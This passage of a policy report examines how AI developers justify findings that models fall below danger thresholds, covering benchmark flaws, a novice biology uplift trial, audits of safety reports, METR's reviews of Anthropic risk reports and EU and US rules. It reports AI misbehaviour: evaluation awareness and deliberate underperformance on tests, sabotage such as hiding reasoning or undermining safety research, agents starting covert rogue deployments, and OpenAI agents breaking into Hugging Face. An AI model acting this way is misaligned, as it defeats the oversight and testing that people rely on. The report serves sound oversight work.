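5. The developer publishes the finding in a system card, which accompanies a new model, or in a risk report, which argues at length how large the risk is and why.

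A mistake at any step carries through to the finding. A developer that overlooks a route to harm won't test for it, and its report will look just as thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of 12 developers and found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways in only two, those of Meta and xAI. No developer had committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

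Step 4 is the hardest for an outsider to check. A benchmark can show that a model solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems, but somebody still has to judge whether the model's help would bring a real person any closer to making a weapon.

### How a capable model can get a reassuring result

Testers may fail to draw out what the model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. Results depend on how testers word the request, which tools they provide, how long they let the model work and how many attempts they allow. If elicitation is poor, a dangerous model can get a low score. Leaving the safety filters on during a test can also lower the score, because a refusal then looks like inability even though a determined user might get round the filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the known problems with published results. Anthropic, OpenAI and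 Google DeepMind test versions of their models that lack the usual refusals, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

Tests can also stop showing differences between models as the models improve. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o1 and the newer o3 had both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers instead required every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a "multi-select" virology test.

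A developer can hardly use a benchmark score to argue that a model is harmless if the model outscored human experts. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published human scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the human scores on the virology test came from the harder version. Even so, it would have changed how most readers understood the results.

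Developers have responded with harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asked its model to predict the outcomes of 21 biology experiments that seven academics had run but not yet published. This is an improvement because the model can't have memorised the answers. But 21 results is a small set, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory, so probably no score would have changed its finding.

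Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is harder to fix. A model with this ability might behave better than usual during a test, or do worse on purpose. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. His *Gemini 4 Argon* finds the same trend in Google's safety report on a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A low score is weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested, though none of this shows that a model has deliberately failed a weapons test.

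Finally, the developer may never have stated what result would count as reaching the threshold. Anthropic again found in November that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence, which came from an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biological and chemical projects with the model's help:

- Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.
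- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.
- No submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

These are proper reasons, specific to the model, and thezvi agrees with the finding. He objects that nobody can tell how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change it. For example, it is unclear whether a feasibility score of 4 would have been enough, or whether 15 working days would have had to become 50. EPA likewise gave no threshold when it certified its rule on reporting lead.

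### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 test attempts, it may still be able to do the task. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

The standard way to express this is an upper bound. If the model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

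(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For 20 trials, the bound is about 14%. The last column of the table shows how a user who can try ten times would fare if the success rate were at the bound.

| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
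| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But to claim a success rate under 1%, a developer needs about 300 failed attempts with no successes, which is usually impractical for a task that takes experts days to set up and grade.

The formula also favours the developer by treating the trials as independent draws from the situations that matter. Twenty runs of one task with the same badly worded prompt are closer to one trial than to 20, and even 300 failures prove little if the model detects the test and performs below its ability.

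### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A more direct approach is to have people do laboratory work and test whether a model helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

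Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no laboratory instruction or protocols. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Graders did not know which group had produced the samples.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

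A developer could truthfully report this as "no significant uplift", but the trial can't rule out that the models doubled the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the tasks turned out to be much harder than that. Doubling the odds would have meant about 12% of the AI group succeeding, or nine or ten people. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have detected an effect of this size only about 36% of the time.

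The range of uncertainty is more informative than the significance test. People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models that cut a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiply them by more than two and a half.

Results on the smaller steps suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis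 deserves less trust than one planned beforehand, but it makes better use of the data than comparing the four people who finished in one group with the five in the other.

Whether the trial supports a negative finding depends on where the threshold is. If a developer had announced beforehand that a threefold uplift on each task would be dangerous, the trial would be fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 were below the threshold. The trial would not settle whether they were below a twofold threshold. A developer that sets no threshold can write "no significant difference" and let readers assume that it means "no uplift".

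The participants were probably not the users to worry about most. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences when people asked for help with assembly, though newer models may have overcome this weakness. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But they also supplied a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, so somebody who succeeded in the trial might still fail badly when working alone.

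Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the models now on sale. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, none of the nine companies it graded had run such a trial on its flagship model. A trial that takes eight weeks, plus months of analysis, is hard to fit into the schedule of a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

### Two ways to treat an uncertain result

Tests often leave doubt about whether a model has reached a danger threshold, so the developer's default matters a lot. The developer can assume that the model is below the threshold until tests show otherwise, or act as if the model has reached it unless it can rule this out.

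Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that completes a dangerous task at least 10% of the time, and a new model has failed all 20 trials. A developer that adds safeguards only after proof that the model reaches 10% can stop testing and release it. A precautionary developer has to add the safeguards, because the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If that developer runs ten more trials and the model fails them all, the upper bound drops to 9.5% and both developers reach the same finding.

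The precautionary default gives developers a better incentive to test well, because any doubt left by poor testing counts against release. Under the other default, a developer that tests less, or does a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities, is less likely to find dangerous ones and so less likely to have to add safeguards.

Precaution can also be the cheaper choice for society even when the danger is unlikely. If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it, precaution is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 2% chance that the model has reached the threshold.

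OpenAI rates models as "High" or, above that, "Critical" in several risk areas. In February 2026 it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the system card. Google seems to reason similarly about Gemini 4 Argon. According to thezvi's summary of the assessment, Google "cannot rule out" that the model has reached various thresholds.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters that stop attackers also stop some legitimate researchers, and Anthropic concedes that its cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, will block some harmless requests. A precautionary rating is also less informative, because a reader who sees "High" can't tell whether the model has a dangerous ability or the tests were too weak to rule one out.

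A developer that treats a model as having reached one threshold as a precaution must also defend its finding that the model is below the next. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. The High rating also means OpenAI found that neither model is Critical in biology and chemistry. thezvi doubts that either is, but says he isn't confident. OpenAI also rated Astra, but not Sol, as High for AI self-improvement. This was its first such rating for a publicly released model, and it shows that the company does not always conclude that a threshold hasn't been reached.

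Anthropic's findings follow the same pattern. On 1 September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its summary doesn't quantify that uncertainty, and the phrase could describe a 2% or a 30% chance of being wrong. Under a strict precautionary rule, a 30% chance would surely have meant treating the model as CB-2. Developers probably have more reason to resist precaution at the higher threshold, where the safeguards are likely to be more expensive and may include not releasing the model widely.

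Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model. It gave two reasons: the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The second reason is a good one because another tester could look for those weaknesses. The first is riskier because modest differences add up. If each new model is 8% more capable than the last, the fifth is 47% more capable than the model that the experts originally judged.

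Companies can also revise their thresholds. In its August risk report, Anthropic describes updates to its thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research. A company ought to revise its definitions as it learns more about a danger, but a finding of "not reached" under the old definition can't be compared with one under the new definition unless the company applies both to the same model.

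Anthropic does use a number for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the company's internal measures do not show one. Outsiders can argue about a doubling in a way they can't about "meaningful" help, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published its own estimate.

### Audits of what developers publish

Three groups have graded developers' documents, each looking at a different part of the argument. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to write STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under these criteria, a report should explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how the testers elicited the model's best work and how human experts did on the same questions. STREAM measures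 how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are.

Reed and colleagues, two of whom had led work on the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their drafts to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. On each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

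All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. One is that a report should state the conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion, and thezvi complained of the same gap 18 months later. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to withhold this information. Details of elicitation might help attackers or competitors, and a company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may not be able to fix a single cut-off. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body and publish an indicative set of results that would have raised the rating, without promising to be bound by it. That seems a reasonable compromise, because even a provisional number would give readers something to compare with the result.

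Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the policies that set these thresholds. They scored 12 developers from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, most of them drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, usually because they relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI did better with its threshold for AI self-improvement, which includes achieving a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

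The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly. For its summer 2026 Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five companies answered.

| Audit | What it graded | Result |
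|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks in three model reports | No report met seven of the criteria |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety policies | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices at nine companies | F (Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI) to C+ (Anthropic) |

The low scores partly reflect the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues describe theirs as aspirational, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. The researchers also graded written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. Their scores for Anthropic predate the policy it adopted in February 2026. The report discloses that SaferAI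 had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%.

The Index relies more on personal judgement. Its experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every subject. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models well. The Index also reports OpenAI's overall grade inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

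Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the Index didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, and some indicators fit such a company badly. But careful findings on dangerous capabilities are more important for open models, since a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the survey, so they may have lost marks for things they do but don't publish.

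Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ specifically for how they test for danger. One of the experts' main criticisms was that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

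## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic is a partial exception to the lack of independent review that the Future of Life Institute's experts criticised. Since 2025 it has let the nonprofit METR read unpublished material behind several of its risk reports and criticise those reports publicly. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its negative findings, although it believed the finding was correct.

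### When the policy requires a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, a report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic must set out the threat, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

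The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusion. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which means either that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that probably include such automation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

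Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it finds that none has, nobody outside the company has to check the report with that finding. There are two partial safeguards. Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in version 3.2 of the policy, adopted on 29 April (Anthropic, 2026). At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so one of them could object if the public version were misleading.

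The terms of a full review are good as written. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its staff working on the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They judge whether the information is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the cuts to the public version are fair. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

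The timing of the reviews is less good, because reviewers may be criticising a decision that the people who made it already have to defend. The chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board considers the report, and describes the practice as an experiment.

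METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has written the main published reviews so far. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

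### A pilot review of an unpublished draft

Anthropic described its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for obligations it might face later. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or planting flaws in software. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already available to customers. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

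Anthropic relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not dependably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company then examined nine ways sabotage might happen and argued that each contributed little risk.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the complete report, a copy showing the planned cuts, a critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company knew of no particular reason why the model's test results would be misleading. When METR asked whether any employee had formally reported a problem, Anthropic replied that it had received no such report about sabotage risks.

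METR then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether they would give the same account. This is a sensible way to check a company's claims, but METR completed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one volunteer's account is weak confirmation of the company's answers.

The follow-up questions did expose a mistake. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that text, which Anthropic partly relies on to detect problems. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the published report could hardly have found the mistake.

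METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Anthropic was too confident it would notice if a model pursued a bad aim or recognised that it was in a test, since a model might do either without writing anything that revealed it. METR thought this unlikely to matter for models with such limited abilities. It also wanted Anthropic to make clearer which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in reports on chemical and biological tests.

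An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, and a few of the 12 were new. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues in the earlier draft, which was easy because it had not yet published its risk report.

METR also found the redactions small, clearly marked and mostly reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not verify the estimate directly, and reviewers who see unpublished figures often have to trust the company that supplied them.

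In March 2026 METR published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, about a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It issued two versions of the review, one about the report Anthropic released on 11 February and one about a revised text METR received on 3 March (METR, 2026). METR used the same arrangement for its next review, which was much more critical.

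### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers four kinds of danger. The page counts below come from its table of contents.

| Danger | Length of section | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | 45 pages | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | 5 pages | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | 17 pages | Very low but not negligible |
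| New types of chemical and biological weapon | 7 pages | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The shortest section has the most confident rating. That can be reasonable, since showing that a model is nowhere near posing a danger takes little space, and Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate research fully. But earlier the same month, the company had written that confidently ruling out a related threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

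The worry about automated research is that it could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or let AI systems with dangerous goals do great harm. In outline, Anthropic argued as follows:

1. Its staff did not think Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company.
2. The model therefore could not fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model could not fully automate those either.
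4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

The first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the older tests for them to rule anything out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

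An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that everybody considered it unlikely, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and said that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. According to METR, however, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing response as a "no".

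Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. That may well be true, but it is a reason to exclude the response rather than count it with the others.

Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, though some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the company meant. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees it contacted, but METR received only summaries of the exchanges. Employees could also tell which result would be convenient, because one heading on the form referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Much like the people in Tetlock's experiments who knew their audience's politics, they were answering to a company whose expectations they knew.

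METR considered the small sample a minor problem. Even if all 16 had answered "no" and Anthropic had picked them at random, by the formula for zero successes up to about 17% of its staff could still disagree. METR was more concerned that employees might be bad at this kind of estimate, because its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt people's judgements about their own work.

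### Fast research with people still in charge

A better survey would not have answered METR's main objection to the last step of the argument, which was that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. Suppose people spend 10 days of a 100-day project deciding what to try and the other 90 writing software, running experiments and analysing results. If AI does those 90 days of work in nine, the project takes 19 days, so research moves about five times as fast even though people still make every important decision.

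The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February already included AI compressing two years of progress into one in its threshold for AI research. The risk report summarised some internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but Anthropic based its conclusion on the claim that the model could not fully automate research.

METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but found no explicit argument for this in the report. It recommended comparing models' performance with that of experts in several fields, and tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research or improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

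METR expected Anthropic to respond by making clear that one respondent had never directly answered the question, and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR therefore removed two of the nine issues from its updated review. Rewording could not fix the other seven, four of them significant, because they concern the design of the survey and the structure of the argument.

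Fewer of METR's objections led to changes than in 2025, when Anthropic could still revise a draft. The two reports made different arguments, so this is only weak evidence that early review works better, but it fits the research on accountability.

Later in the year, Anthropic relied more on measures of how fast its models were improving, as in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. These measures are closer to the evidence METR had asked for, although the company may have made the change anyway as its models improved.

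### Why METR still agreed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR some further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence useful but not sufficient.

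In this report's terms, METR judged the finding unjustified but not wrong, as US wildlife biologists did with some of the fire-prevention assessments. Someone who reads only METR's summary table could miss this, because the table marks the overall finding "Agree" and lists no "critical" issues. METR reserved "critical" for problems serious enough to make it reject a key conclusion, and it would probably have used that label without the outside evidence.

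Most of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release. It may not support the next one either, because by the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

The lack of public reports is also stronger evidence against some dangers than others. People would probably hear about it if customers were automating whole fields of science, but a company that used a model to speed up its own confidential research would have less reason to tell anyone.

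### Choosing and restraining the reviewer

Anthropic invited METR to do these reviews and decided what to show it. A later rule requires the Trust to approve a reviewer, but Anthropic still makes the selection. Under the policy, a reviewer's income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. METR refuses payment, which addresses the concern about income, but its reputation is harder to separate from the companies because much of its best-known work requires access that they can withdraw.

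For the May review, METR had also agreed that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the text or block publication altogether. METR could disclose that information had been removed. Anthropic used neither power, and allowing criticism of its own report to be published is some evidence of good faith. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. In future, METR wants to limit such rights to redactions. A general veto would be incompatible with the policy's current terms for a full review.

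METR spent ten weeks on the 2025 review. In 2026 it received the extra material on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, 52 days later. Anthropic normally asks for comments within 30 days, which would have been tight in both cases, especially if METR needed to ask questions and wait for answers.

Anthropic had released the models before METR began its review, so an adverse review could not have stopped the release. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether an assessment is adequate, whatever a reviewer thinks. METR's role is therefore closest to that of Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, except that a British department can't veto the committee's opinions.

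There are also few reviewers to choose from. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks expertise in such fields. No other organisation seems to have published a full review of those sections.

### Building a separate case

A reviewer who checks a developer's argument starts with the dangers and evidence the developer chose. METR could see that Anthropic's survey was weak because Anthropic had presented it, but a danger that the developer never mentions is harder to notice. An outside reviewer could instead gather evidence and reach its own conclusion.

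In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to the most capable models the company was using internally, along with unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it.

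| | Review of pilot report, 2025 | Review of automated research section, 2026 | Four-company assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the case | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR |
| What it covered | Two models already on sale | One model already on sale, and weaker ones | The companies' internal use of AI, including unreleased models |
| Company's power over publication | Review of the text, which METR understood to be for confidential information | Redactions and a general veto | Redactions, but no right to approve the public report |
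| What the company removed | Nothing | Nothing | Some details |

The assessment covered each company's use of AI over a month, rather than one model at its release. This is useful because a company may use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it.

METR gained editorial freedom but accepted other limits. Any company could have left without explanation before it approved the use of its information, so an alarming result about that company might have gone unreported. Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned this explicitly only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

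METR openly acknowledges that needing companies' cooperation affected its reporting. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Most of these choices are defensible individually, but together they make a public report milder than it might have been.

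A company can limit an independent investigation by restricting its scope. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it later let three researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, restricted the researchers to one week of a two-month episode, and allowed them in its offices for only a few days. METR still produced a 91-page report with alarming new details. OpenAI did invite the researchers in, as it stressed, but the problem is that it could have chosen not to.

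### The second half of 2026

Anthropic published another risk report in August. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust could have asked for an outside review but did not, and says that in the Trust's place he would request one next time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, reports that Anthropic had raised its rating for risks from misaligned models after a series of cybersecurity incidents. The company described some weaknesses in its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version. It makes sense not to publish instructions for evading a monitor, but an outside reviewer could have told readers whether the hidden weaknesses were serious.

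In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study probably comes from a round of assessments that METR dates from August to October 2026. Its main result, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

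METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting this possibility in its February argument. The faster period began in October 2025, before Opus 4.6 came out, so research may already have been speeding up when Anthropic based its argument on the absence of full automation. The new estimate doesn't show that the February finding about Opus 4.6 was wrong, because faster progress is not itself a catastrophe and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

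Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her conclusion is debatable, because METR's central estimate is right at the doubling that the policy describes and the lower end of its range is well below it. The policy also compares progress with a period when AI contributed little to research, and 2024 and 2025 may not fit that description. If AI was already helping then, the increase over a period without its help could be larger than METR's figure.

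Readers can't settle this from the published study, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. An outside assessment can therefore have the same defect as a company's own report, though it matters that METR told readers about it.

If Anthropic accepted Cotra's reading, its models would count as highly capable, and any heavily redacted risk report covering them would need an outside review. Under the policy, Anthropic itself decides whether its models count as highly capable.

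## Legal duties to justify and review findings about frontier AI risk

Anthropic can rewrite its policy on when its risk reports need outside review. The European Union and three US states have taken some decisions of this kind away from frontier AI developers. Their rules differ on whether a developer must give reasons for finding a risk low, who checks the finding and when, and what happens if the finding is inadequate.

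| Law or code | What the developer must write | Who checks it, and when | If it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | The European Commission, with no stated deadline | The model stays under the stricter rules |
| EU Code of Practice | A detailed justification | Outside evaluators before release, with exceptions; the AI Office from release | The Commission can test the model, impose fines and, in urgent cases, block it |
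| Illinois, SB 315 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | An auditor, once a year from 2028 | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar disclosures | No required audit | The state can seek civil penalties |

### Arguing that a large model poses no systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU market). The law presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. *Article 52* (European Commission) lets the developer argue in its notice that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments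 if they are not "sufficiently substantiated".

This is a strict way to treat a negative finding. The provider of a recruitment tool can declare it exempt from the high-risk rules and start selling it, but the developer of a very large model has to persuade the Commission. The developer might show that it trained the model inefficiently and that older models already on sale outscore the new one on every test of dangerous ability.

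The public may never see these arguments, because Article 52 doesn't require anyone to publish them or the Commission's reasons for accepting them. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but the only sign of a successful argument would be the model's absence from that list.

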